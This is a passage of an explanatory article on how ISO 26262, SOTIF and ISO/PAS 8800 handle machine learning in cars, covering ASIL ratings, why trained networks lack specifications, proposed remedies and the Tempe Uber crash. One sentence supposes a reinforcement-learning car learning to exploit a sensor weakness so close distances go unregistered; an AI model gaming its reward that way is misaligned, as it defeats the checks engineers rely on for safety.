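# Automotive AI safety standards (ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800) as precedents for machine-learning standards

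## What did road-vehicle safety standards require before machine learning?

Road-vehicle safety standards set out how car makers and their suppliers should develop, check and document the electronics and software on which a vehicle's safety depends. Three of them are relevant to machine learning. ISO 26262, published in 2011, deals with faults, such as a short-circuited sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), deals with harm that a system causes even though nothing in it has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with components whose behaviour is learned from data.

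Cars were among the first safety-critical products to use large neural networks, so the committees behind these documents were early to face the problem of judging the safety of a component that nobody has fully specified. Drafters of AI standards in other fields now face the same problem. The committees started from ISO 26262, a standard for software that engineers program, and the two later documents, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800, rely on its vocabulary.

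### What an ISO standard is

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Experts from the member countries draft its standards in technical committees, and the committee for road vehicles prepared ISO 26262. ISO cannot enforce its standards. A company has to follow one only if it chooses to claim conformity, or if a law or a customer requires it. According to *Help & FAQ*, a page from another ISO committee, ISO/TC 154, a product conforms only if it meets every mandatory requirement in the standard's "normative" sections. The remaining "informative" sections give explanations and examples, which a developer may depart from.

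ISO documents differ in how much agreement they need. The current rules of procedure from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2026) require the most agreement for an International Standard. At least two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. A Technical Specification, which covers a subject still under development, needs the same two-thirds but has no limit on votes against. A committee may publish a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) by simple majority when there is an urgent market need. A PAS can contain requirements, like a full standard. It may not conflict with an existing International Standard, but it may compete with another PAS on the same subject. The label on ISO/PAS 8800 therefore means that its committee wanted to publish it quickly, and the agreement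 behind it may be weaker than the agreement behind ISO 26262.

### From IEC 61508 to ISO 26262

Several industries have adapted IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262 is the automotive version. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) summarize IEC 61508 as two principles: a safety life cycle, which is an engineering process for finding and removing design errors, and a probabilistic analysis of what happens when parts fail.

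The two principles correspond to two kinds of fault. A random hardware fault occurs unpredictably in one copy of a component, as when a wheel-speed sensor develops an internal short. Engineers can estimate how often such faults occur across many copies, and they can add diagnostics or a spare. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design or code, as when a brake-control algorithm keeps repeating its last command if no new sensor reading arrives. Every copy has the mistake, and it appears whenever the same circumstances recur. Software does not wear out, so all of its faults are systematic, and ISO 26262 relies on a disciplined development process to prevent them.

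The first edition of ISO 26262 covered only series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, as Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) note in *Safely Entering the Deep*. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles, and guidance for semiconductors. Its list of main changes has no entry on machine learning. A third edition is in preparation. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project record at the German standards body, dates the start of work on a new Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, to October 2024.

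The ISO 26262 series covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The standard allows some risk and defines "unreasonable" by what society finds morally acceptable in a given context. Its scope excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system performs when it works exactly as its designers intended. ISO 21448 later addressed that omission.

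### Hazard analysis and risk assessment

The rest of ISO 26262 depends on an analysis that engineers carry out before they design any safety mechanism. They first define the "item", which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes as the system, or group of systems, that provides a function at the level of the whole vehicle. The item sets the boundary within which the standard applies. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) states that engineers then assess the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms. Otherwise, a planned safeguard could lower the rating that justifies building it.

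Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) give a public worked example of the procedure in the first edition of ISO 26262 in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, written for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. They assessed an ordinary hydraulic brake system with antilock brakes, traction control and stability control. For each function, they asked what would happen if the system performed it too strongly, too weakly, too early, too late or not at all. They identified nine vehicle-level hazards, including unintended deceleration, insufficient deceleration and loss of steering control through the brakes.

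A "hazardous event" is a hazard combined with a driving situation. For example, brakes that seize can kill on a fast road but are a nuisance in a car park. Becker and colleagues built 201 situations from six variables: speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and the presence of pedestrians. Analysts rate each event on three scales.

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). One method in the standard assigns S3 when the chance of an injury in the top two grades of the Abbreviated Injury Scale exceeds 10%.
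- **Exposure** runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It concerns how often the vehicle is in the situation, and has nothing to do with how often the fault occurs. In the brake study, E4 fits a situation that can take up more than 10% of driving time.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). The yardstick is an average driver, though people outside the vehicle may also be able to avoid the harm.

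The three ratings together give the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Below A comes QM, for "quality management", which means that the company's normal quality process is enough. The standard prints a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut that reproduces it: add the three digits. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and the maximum of 10 gives D. Anything lower, or any rating of zero, gives no ASIL. For events of the highest severity, S3, the sums work out as follows:

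| Controllability | E4 | E3 | E2 | E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 (hardest to control) | D | C | B | A |
| C2 | C | B | A | QM |
| C1 (easiest to control) | B | A | QM | QM |

Suppose a fault fully applies the brakes on a motorway with traffic close behind. A rear-end collision at that speed can be fatal, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is routine, so exposure is E4. The driver cannot release brakes that the pedal did not apply, and the driver behind has almost no time to react, so controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. These ratings are an illustration, but Becker and colleagues also arrived at ASIL D for unintended deceleration, and only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 produces that level.

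If the same braking fault could cause harm only in a situation that drivers seldom meet, say one rated E2, the sum would fall to 8 and the ASIL to B. The other ratings would not change, and the crash would be just as deadly. Becker and colleagues give the real case of a car that starts to turn without being steered during an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at high speed. They rated it S3 and C3, but rated exposure only E2 because drivers rarely perform such a manoeuvre, which made the result B.

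An analyst could exploit this sensitivity to exposure by splitting "motorway driving" by conditions such as darkness, rain and bends until each situation is rare enough for a low rating. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) avoids fine-grained situations for this reason. Analysts must also keep the highest ASIL that a hazard receives in any situation, so one rare case cannot lower the level. The German carmakers' association, the VDA, publishes a catalogue of situations with exposure ratings as a shared reference.

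Hazard classification still depends on judgement. Becker and colleagues report that their analysts never agreed on the controllability of unintended acceleration. For the same situation, one chose C2 and another C3, which changes the result by one ASIL. The task has not been easy to automate either. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with large language models, includes a crude baseline of fixed rules, one of which starts every highway scenario at exposure class E4. The baseline beat 12 of 18 language-model configurations on severity and 13 on controllability, although all 18 beat it on exposure.

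*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives typical ratings of ASIL D for inadvertent airbag deployment and some self-steering failures, ASIL B for loss of brake lights, and ASIL A for failure of the rear lights on both sides.

Each hazardous event with an ASIL then needs a safety goal, a top-level requirement that carries the same ASIL. For the braking example, Becker and colleagues wrote: "Prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions." They add that some manufacturers quantify "unintended", such as 0.2 g. One goal can cover several similar hazards, and they wrote eight goals for their nine hazards.

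Engineers derive functional safety requirements from the safety goals and assign them to parts of the system. The brake study has 198 such requirements. Unintended deceleration, which could cause the motorway crash, can occur if the control module raises the brake pressure when neither the driver nor any other vehicle system has requested braking. The module might do so because of a hardware fault, a firmware crash or an error in the logic that arbitrates between competing requests. Engineers set a countermeasure against each cause, such as hardware diagnostics, periodic checks or a layered monitor. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its goal, so a few lines of arbitration code can be rated ASIL D because of a judgement about motorway traffic.

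### The V-model and the technique tables

Part 6 of ISO 26262 governs software and arranges its development in a V. On the left arm, engineers start with software safety requirements, divide the software into components with defined interactions (the architecture), and then specify each small unit in enough detail for someone to code it. Coding is at the bottom of the V. On the right arm, according to Mohseni and colleagues, unit tests check the code against the unit design, integration tests check the interactions against the architecture, and verification tests check the whole against the safety requirements.

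The V shape is meant to provide traceability. An assessor should be able to trace any unit up to the hazard it helps prevent, and any hazard to the tests that show how the software deals with it. The standard also calls for evidence that testing was thorough. Depending on the ASIL, the unit tests must execute every statement, take every branch, or show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. All of this requires a complete specification on the left arm of the V, which a trained network does not have.

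How much work a developer must do at each stage depends on the ASIL, through tables of techniques. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques in the first edition's Part 6, of which 34 apply to single units and the rest to the architecture. They reproduce the table for handling errors at the architectural level:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
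| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

A double plus means "highly recommended", a single plus means "recommended", and "o" means the standard makes no recommendation for or against. Static recovery returns the software to a known good state after an error. Graceful degradation gives up less important functions to preserve the vital ones. For example, if a brake controller's wheel-speed signal appears unreliable, the controller might switch off the antilock function and leave the driver with plain hydraulic braking. Independent parallel redundancy runs separate implementations side by side, so a mistake in one won't necessarily appear in another. Correcting codes add extra bits to stored or transmitted data, which the software can use to repair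 small corruptions.

The table's recommendations become stronger as the ASIL rises. No method is highly recommended at A or B. Graceful degradation is highly recommended at C, and at D redundancy is highly recommended as well, which Salay and colleagues treat as in effect a requirement. The table sets no maximum failure rate for the finished software. The ASIL determines how much the developer must do to avoid and contain mistakes, and the product's safety is inferred from that work.

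### Trained models

This scheme treats a machine-learning component as another piece of software, but no programmer writes its decision rules. Salay and colleagues therefore distinguish a "programmed component" from an "ML component", which is a trained model. Camera images are usually interpreted by a neural network, whose behaviour is determined by numerical weights. A network that was state of the art in 2018 had hundreds of millions of them, according to Borg and colleagues. Training automatically adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs for a set of examples come close to the desired ones, such as the label "pedestrian" for a picture of a pedestrian.

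Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. The model learns from the training data. The developers use the validation data to compare versions of the model and choose settings, and they hold back the test data for a final measurement on examples that played no part in either. (In safety engineering "validation" has another meaning, namely the check that a finished system achieves its safety goals in the vehicle.)

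The final measurement gives an error rate, the share of inputs for which the output is wrong. A model that misses 20 pedestrians in 1,000 test pictures has an error rate of 2% on that set. This is an estimate from a sample, and Mohseni and colleagues point out that the rate on the open road can be higher than the rate on the test data. Even on the test data, the rate is seldom zero. Salay and colleagues conclude that developers must assume such a component will sometimes fail, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

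## Why could ISO 26262 not be applied to a trained network?

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can write down everything a component should do before they build it. Nobody can do this for a component that recognizes pedestrians in camera images, and most of the standard's conflict with machine learning follows from that.

### The specification problem

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, who worked at the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the parts supplier Bosch, described the problem in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), a year after the standard's first edition appeared. The paper covered driver assistance in general and treated machine learning as one technique among several.

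Engineers need assumptions about the world to turn a safety goal into a technical requirement. One goal for an airbag is that it must not open when there is no accident. A controller cannot measure "accident", so engineers define it as acceleration above a threshold in a certain direction. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened as specified and led to a crash.

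The airbag's specification was oversimplified but complete. It defined an output for every possible acceleration, so engineers could study in advance where that output would be wrong. A camera-based system has no such rule. Its developers may have thousands of hours of labelled driving footage, but the footage covers a tiny share of all possible situations and specifies nothing for images outside it. Spanfelner and colleagues call this an "underspecified" model. Developers define the remaining behaviour by tuning or training, after they have made the main design decisions.

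This leaves a gap in the V-model. Engineers cannot translate the safety goals at the top into requirements they can check one by one, and the unit tests at the bottom show only that the general-purpose components work. For a neural network, the standard's code-coverage rules would have developers test every untrained neuron, which would not show whether the trained network brakes when it should. Training does not close the gap either, because reproducing the training examples guarantees correct behavior only on those examples.

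Spanfelner and colleagues also describe a radar-based emergency brake. It should brake only when a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable, since needless braking can cause a rear-end crash. The radar does not measure height, so it may mistake a drink can or a gully cover for a car. A better sensor could remove those two cases, but the developers would still be judging an endless variety of objects from a sample. They could also make the system less ready to brake, but it would then miss some real collisions. Spanfelner and colleagues consider such weaknesses unavoidable, however good sensors and computers become.

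Salay and colleagues later asked what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian would be. They cite psychological research suggesting that rules capture everyday human categories only in part, and that people also need examples. Salay and Czarnecki tried to write such a rule in a longer follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). Under their rule, an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But the rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair, or someone whose head is hidden behind another object. It also relies on "leg", "arm" and "head", which are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian".

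A training set is a poor substitute for a specification because it covers only the examples in it, while a specification can cover infinitely many inputs, including ones nobody has seen. Dangerous situations are rare, so even a training set that represents ordinary driving well may contain few of them.

Salay and colleagues accept that a trained network can be partly specified. "Identify pedestrians" is abstract, but it works as a high-level requirement that engineers can trace to a hazard. Developers can also specify what data they need and check the collected data against that specification. But they lack requirements between these two levels that define the correct output for each possible image.

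### Four properties and five areas of impact

Salay and colleagues list four properties of trained models that affect safety. The first is the error rate, which is seldom zero even on the test data. The second is non-transparency, since an assessor cannot read a neural network's weights and judge whether its logic is sound, though some other kinds of model are easier to interpret. The third is that models learn from samples and may overfit, picking up incidental details of the training set that do not hold elsewhere. The fourth is instability. Training can produce quite different weights from the same data, and changing the data can alter the result again, so developers who retrain a network may be unable to reuse parts of their earlier safety assessment.

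With these properties in mind, Salay and colleagues went through the ten parts of the first edition and found five places where the standard should treat a trained component differently from other software. One is in the hazard analysis and four are in the software part.

ISO 26262's definition of a hazard requires a malfunction, so its hazard analysis leaves out dangers that arise when a system is working properly. For example, a driver who trusts a steering assistant too much may stop watching the road. Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition, though they found that the existing one already covers some unusual failures. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A car penalized for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. The standard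 covers this behaviour because engineers can trace it to a fault in the reward.

The second area is faults and failures. Machine learning has its own faults, such as an unsuitable network structure or bad training data, but they lead to an ordinary failure, a wrong output for some input. Salay and colleagues conclude that the standard's failure analysis still applies and that developers mainly need new tools for finding the faults. The other three areas are the use of a training set instead of a specification, the share of the system that is learned, and the tables of required techniques.

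### How many techniques still apply

To see how much of ISO 26262's software part could still be used for a trained network, Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 of its 75 techniques that apply to single units. They assumed that programmers would still write the architecture connecting those units.

A technique counted as "Ok" if it worked on a trained model without modification. Most of these are black-box techniques, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, such as testing with values at the edge of the permitted range. Fault injection also qualifies, because testers can break links in a network or change its weights at random. A technique counted as "Adapt" if it would work after some change. A walk-through, for example, would need changing because reviewers cannot step through a neural network as they do through code. The rest, such as the rule against using one variable name for several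 purposes, concern only code and counted as "N/A".

About 40% of the techniques were in the last group. The share was much the same whether Salay and colleagues counted all techniques or only the highly recommended ones. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong to the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. Salay and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the tables require closer scrutiny of the code as the ASIL rises, whereas the techniques that carry over best do not examine the code.

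These counts measure only whether a developer could use a technique. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* that the counts do not measure how well the usable techniques deal with the new hazards and failures. For instance, testing every untrained neuron is possible but proves very little.

Salay and Czarnecki took a different approach and asked which obstacle does the most damage. They separated verification, meaning methods that check a design or its code against the requirements, from testing. For each ASIL they added up the methods that remain usable, counting a highly recommended method twice, and divided by the same sum for all methods. They then averaged the results over the four ASILs:

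| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Lack of a specification lowers the scores for verification and testing by about half. Lack of interpretability lowers the verification score by three-quarters but hardly affects the testing score. The table lists these obstacles separately, but a neural network that recognizes pedestrians has both, so its scores can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

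### Three requirements, line by line

Salay and Czarnecki also reviewed each requirement in Part 6 and rewrote those that did not fit. Three of the rewritten requirements show how much the obstacles differ.

Requirement 8.4.4 lists design principles for source code, such as limited use of pointers, no recursion and no unconditional jumps. Nearly all of these are irrelevant to a trained network, but the requirement also states their aims, including simplicity, readability, robustness and testability, which still make sense. The mismatch is partly due to the standard's wording. Salay and colleagues had noted that the same rules also make it hard to accept programs in mature functional languages, so the problem is not specific to machine learning. They suggested that the standard should state the intent of each technique and leave the choice of method open. That would solve the problem of inapplicable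 rules, such as those about variable names, but it would not make a network readable, and Salay and Czarnecki found no generally accepted design principles that would.

Under requirement 6.4.1, software safety requirements must cover every function whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. No complete specification of a trained network's behaviour exists, so rewording the requirement cannot solve the problem. The revised version instead requires developers to write the strongest partial specification of behaviour they can and to specify the data for training, validation and testing. A further amendment requires them to check that the two specifications together adequately cover the possible inputs.

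Under requirement 9.4.3, unit tests must demonstrate "the specified functionality". Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, whatever the ASIL. A programmer can correct a known error in ordinary code, but a trained model almost always gets some test examples wrong. The standard allows a very low failure rate in hardware, because nobody can eliminate random faults. Borg and colleagues report that engineers at workshops with the Swedish automotive industry asked whether they could treat a network's misclassifications as "hardware failures", and whether the standard's numerical targets for hardware would then apply, but the workshops answered neither question.

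The specification problem also predates machine learning. Spanfelner and colleagues argued that a standard that excluded every system with an imperfect model of the world would exclude airbags and electronic stability control, and so be "largely useless". Unlike airbag engineers, who can examine their model before they build anything, a network's developers have nothing comparable to examine until training is over.

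### The proposed remedies

Salay and Czarnecki would have developers first ask whether they need machine learning, and program any safety requirement they can specify completely. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" cannot be completely specified, but in their view "detect obstacles within 10 meters" can, because engineers can combine suitable sensors with conventional signal processing. The radar that mistakes a drink can for a car suggests that this is optimistic, because although detecting an object may be easy to specify, deciding whether it justifies emergency braking is not.

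Where developers do need machine learning, they can still write a partial specification, which is a constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy. One kind is a necessary condition, such as a rule that any object the model classifies as a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. Another kind is an invariant, which requires the model's answer to stay the same when the image changes in a way that should not matter, such as when snow is added to a street scene. An invariant covers an unlimited number of images, and developers can write one without defining "pedestrian". Developers can use such constraints to generate and check data, to guide training, to test the finished model and to catch errors while the vehicle is driving.

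A partial specification leaves many errors undetected. At a high ASIL, Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone can make the remaining error rate acceptable, because the number of possible situations grows too quickly with the number of things that can vary. They want the standard to require fault tolerance as well. A car could carry two pedestrian recognizers built from different models and training sets, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of failure. This catches only errors that the two do not share. Alternatively, engineers could define a "safety envelope" of behaviour known to be safe and let the trained component choose only within it. Salay and Czarnecki also describe a fallback for when the network reports a pedestrian with low confidence. A simple program then treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian.

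Spanfelner and colleagues had proposed accepting some residual risk and measuring it. Developers would identify the conditions that degrade recognition, test the system on enough real data to estimate how often it violates a safety goal, and compare the result with a rate agreed in advance. They would keep monitoring vehicles after release. ISO 26262 required such calculations only for random hardware faults, so the proposal was a larger change than it may appear.

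### The advice against end-to-end driving

Salay and his colleagues assume in all their remedies that the trained part is one component among others. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network to turn raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Salay and his colleagues cite a 2016 project that trained a network to steer this way, without separate components for detecting lanes or planning a path.

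An end-to-end network has no software units in the standard's sense. Researchers may find parts that perform distinct functions, but those parts emerge during training, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. Engineers therefore have no stable parts to assign requirements or tests to. In some cases an end-to-end network also needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the level of components. They added that a single component can cause the same problems if it is large enough, and that its size and complexity are hard to judge when nobody can interpret it.

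The main reason for this advice is that end-to-end networks do not fit the standard. Salay and colleagues offer no evidence that these networks drive less safely, and they acknowledge some recent successes. The industry has not followed the advice. Tesla, for example, replaced hand-written code for city driving with an end-to-end network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released to customers in 2024 as a system the driver must supervise. Engineers can still do a hazard analysis for such a car, because it concerns the whole vehicle, but they have difficulty dividing the resulting requirements among software units. Neither Salay and Czarnecki nor Radlak and colleagues cover end-to-end systems in their adaptations of the standard.

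### The second edition

Spanfelner and colleagues asked for the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover systems that are unsafe without being faulty. ISO instead covered them in a separate document, ISO 21448, and the main changes in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 did not include machine learning. Radlak and colleagues state that the existing automotive standards still did not cover machine learning, and that IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, explicitly recommends against artificial intelligence algorithms.

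Researchers disagreed about what to do next. Borg and colleagues thought that incremental updates to ISO 26262 would not be enough and that new standards would probably be needed. They also surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 20 of them in the automotive sector. Of the 49, 29 agreed that their organizations found it particularly difficult to check features based on machine learning, and only 10 thought their organizations were well prepared. The respondents were volunteers, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the survey is better evidence of concern in the industry than of what the standard permits.

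Radlak and colleagues, most of whom worked at the safety consultancy exida, preferred to keep the existing framework. They argued that a new standard would take a long time and might contradict established ones. ISO 26262 also leaves much open to interpretation. For example, it names fault injection without defining the test in detail, so developers could define an equivalent for networks. Radlak and colleagues assigned each machine-learning activity to one of the standard's existing work products, the documents that a developer must produce as evidence, and illustrated the scheme with a lane-detection system. They left pass/fail criteria out of scope, so the scheme specifies which document should contain the lane detector's error rate but not what error rate would be acceptable.

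## What did ISO 21448 (SOTIF) add?

ISO published ISO 21448 as a Publicly Available Specification in January 2019 and as an International Standard in June 2022. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are shortcomings in a system's specification or performance.

ISO 26262 assumes that a system is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the current edition of ISO 21448, drops that assumption for systems that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret their surroundings, such as automatic emergency braking and automated driving. ISO 21448 also broadens ISO 26262's definition of a hazard, as Salay and colleagues had recommended, by replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

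The standard leaves out existing functions that engineers already have trusted ways to test and gives airbags as an example, so the airbag that opened over a pothole is outside its scope.

### Insufficiencies, triggering conditions and misuse

ISO (2022) divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the description of what the system should do. For example, if the designers never considered an uncommon road sign, the system cannot respond to it properly. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor.

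An insufficiency causes harm only when some circumstance on the road, called a "triggering condition", activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but could expect. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes that behaviour harder to control or its results worse, as when a driver who should be supervising the car falls asleep. Deliberate tampering is out of scope, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cyberattacks.

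### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, reconstructs how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

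| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
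| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) and was 74 metres away. A steady deceleration of less than 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time, and Uber allowed the software to use up to 7 m/s². But the software did not predict that Herzberg would enter the car's path.

The system predicted an object's path from its past movements and a typical goal for its class, such as following a lane. Each time the system changed Herzberg's classification, it stopped using her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

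At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed harder or more abrupt braking than the system's limits allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, and it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Spanfelner and colleagues had described the same trade-off for radar-based brakes.

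After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It calculated that hard braking could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The operator had looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

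The investigators did not use SOTIF terms, and the crash happened before ISO published the 2019 document. The 2022 definitions would sort the case roughly as follows:

| Item | Category |
|---|---|
| Sensors and computers | No fault reported |
| Unstable classification of the pedestrian | Performance insufficiency |
| Loss of movement history after each reclassification | Insufficiency of specification |
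| No goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk | Insufficiency of specification |
| One-second delay, and no hard braking merely to soften an impact | Insufficiency of specification |
| A person pushing a bicycle across the road between crosswalks | Triggering condition |
| Operator looking at a phone | Indirect misuse |
| No adequate safeguard against an inattentive operator | Second functional insufficiency |

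The last two rows are related. When indirect misuse contributes to harm, ISO expects to find two insufficiencies, one behind the hazardous behaviour and another behind the failure to prevent or detect the misuse.

The lost movement history is the hardest item to classify. The software followed its design, but the design was a mistake, and ISO 26262 counts design mistakes as systematic faults. ISO acknowledges that a reader could interpret all functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but justifies a separate standard because these insufficiencies need different countermeasures.

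In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) find this separation unhelpful for highly automated cars. They describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks elsewhere. They note that engineers outside the car industry treat a sensor's weakness as part of functional safety. They also argue that two parallel frameworks duplicate work and can leave gaps in responsibility.

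### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. A hazardous scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when developers discover it, and to Area 1 when they change the system to handle it safely.

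In the earlier example of the emergency brake that reacts to a road sign, the developers first describe the function and its limits. They then identify needless braking as a hazard, assess how much harm it could cause, and decide how much risk they will tolerate. Next they look for weaknesses in the sensors and algorithms, and for circumstances that could expose them, such as a bend that makes a sign appear to be straight ahead of the car.

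If the system's response to such a sign is unacceptable, the developers can improve the sensor or the classifier, restrict the function (for example, by capping the strength or length of automatic braking), hand control to the driver, or take measures against misuse. They return to the specification after any change, because a system that brakes less readily for signs may also brake less readily for stationary cars.

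They then test the known scenarios, including the difficult signs, and look for evidence about scenarios they have not thought of. Finally, they decide whether to approve release, and they monitor the cars in use.

The Tempe crossing should have been an Area 2 scenario. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, and the NTSB faulted Uber for its handling of an "anticipated" risk. How reclassification interacted with lost history may have been less obvious, but a test with a pedestrian crossing between crosswalks could have revealed it. The crash is therefore better evidence for the standard's methods for known scenarios than for its methods for unknown ones. The standard would not have bound Uber, because it applies to systems in series-production vehicles and Uber's car was a prototype.

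### Changes between 2019 and 2022

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2 of the industry's automation scale. At these levels the car controls its steering, speed or both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car monitors the road, but the driver must be ready to take over. Level 4 needs no driver within stated conditions, and Level 5 has no such limits. ISO said developers could consider the document for Levels 3 to 5 but warned that additional measures might be needed.

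The 2022 standard covers Levels 1 to 5 of driving automation and has 181 pages, compared with 54 in the 2019 version. It adds a clause on monitoring vehicles after release. It also replaces the term "triggering events" with "triggering conditions", and the new definition allows for several conditions that build up gradually.

The 2019 definition of SOTIF, which BSI's *Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF)* (2023) reproduces, names both functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse as sources of hazards. The 2022 definition drops misuse. A driver's inattention is still in scope, but the standard now treats the car's inability to prevent or detect it as a shortcoming of the system. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to blame an accident entirely on the driver.

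SOTIF's coverage of machine learning grew between 2019 and 2021, but it added few obligations. The 2019 document had a two-page annex on "off-line training", meaning training done before a model goes into use. In the ballot draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the corresponding text is Annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning", which takes up about six pages. Annex D is informative, so a developer can claim conformity without following it.

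The published standard's bibliography lists research on uncertainty in computer vision, on explaining black-box models, and on "Clever Hans" predictors, which reach correct answers for the wrong reasons. The order of the entries suggests that Annex D.2 draws on this research.

In the main text, ISO assigns the functional insufficiencies of "artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448. A neural network that misses some pedestrians therefore has a performance insufficiency, and its developers must look for the conditions that cause the misses. This brings a trained model's error rate into the safety process, which ISO 26262 did not do. But Mohseni and colleagues observe that the 2019 version of SOTIF treated the model as a black box and simply suggested methods to improve its performance and robustness.

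### How much driving is enough?

ISO 21448 requires developers to set an "acceptance criterion", which states how much risk is tolerable. One of ISO's examples is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The "validation target" is the test result that would show the criterion is met, such as no hazardous behaviour in Y hours of driving. ISO doesn't specify X or Y in these examples, but elementary statistics can relate them.

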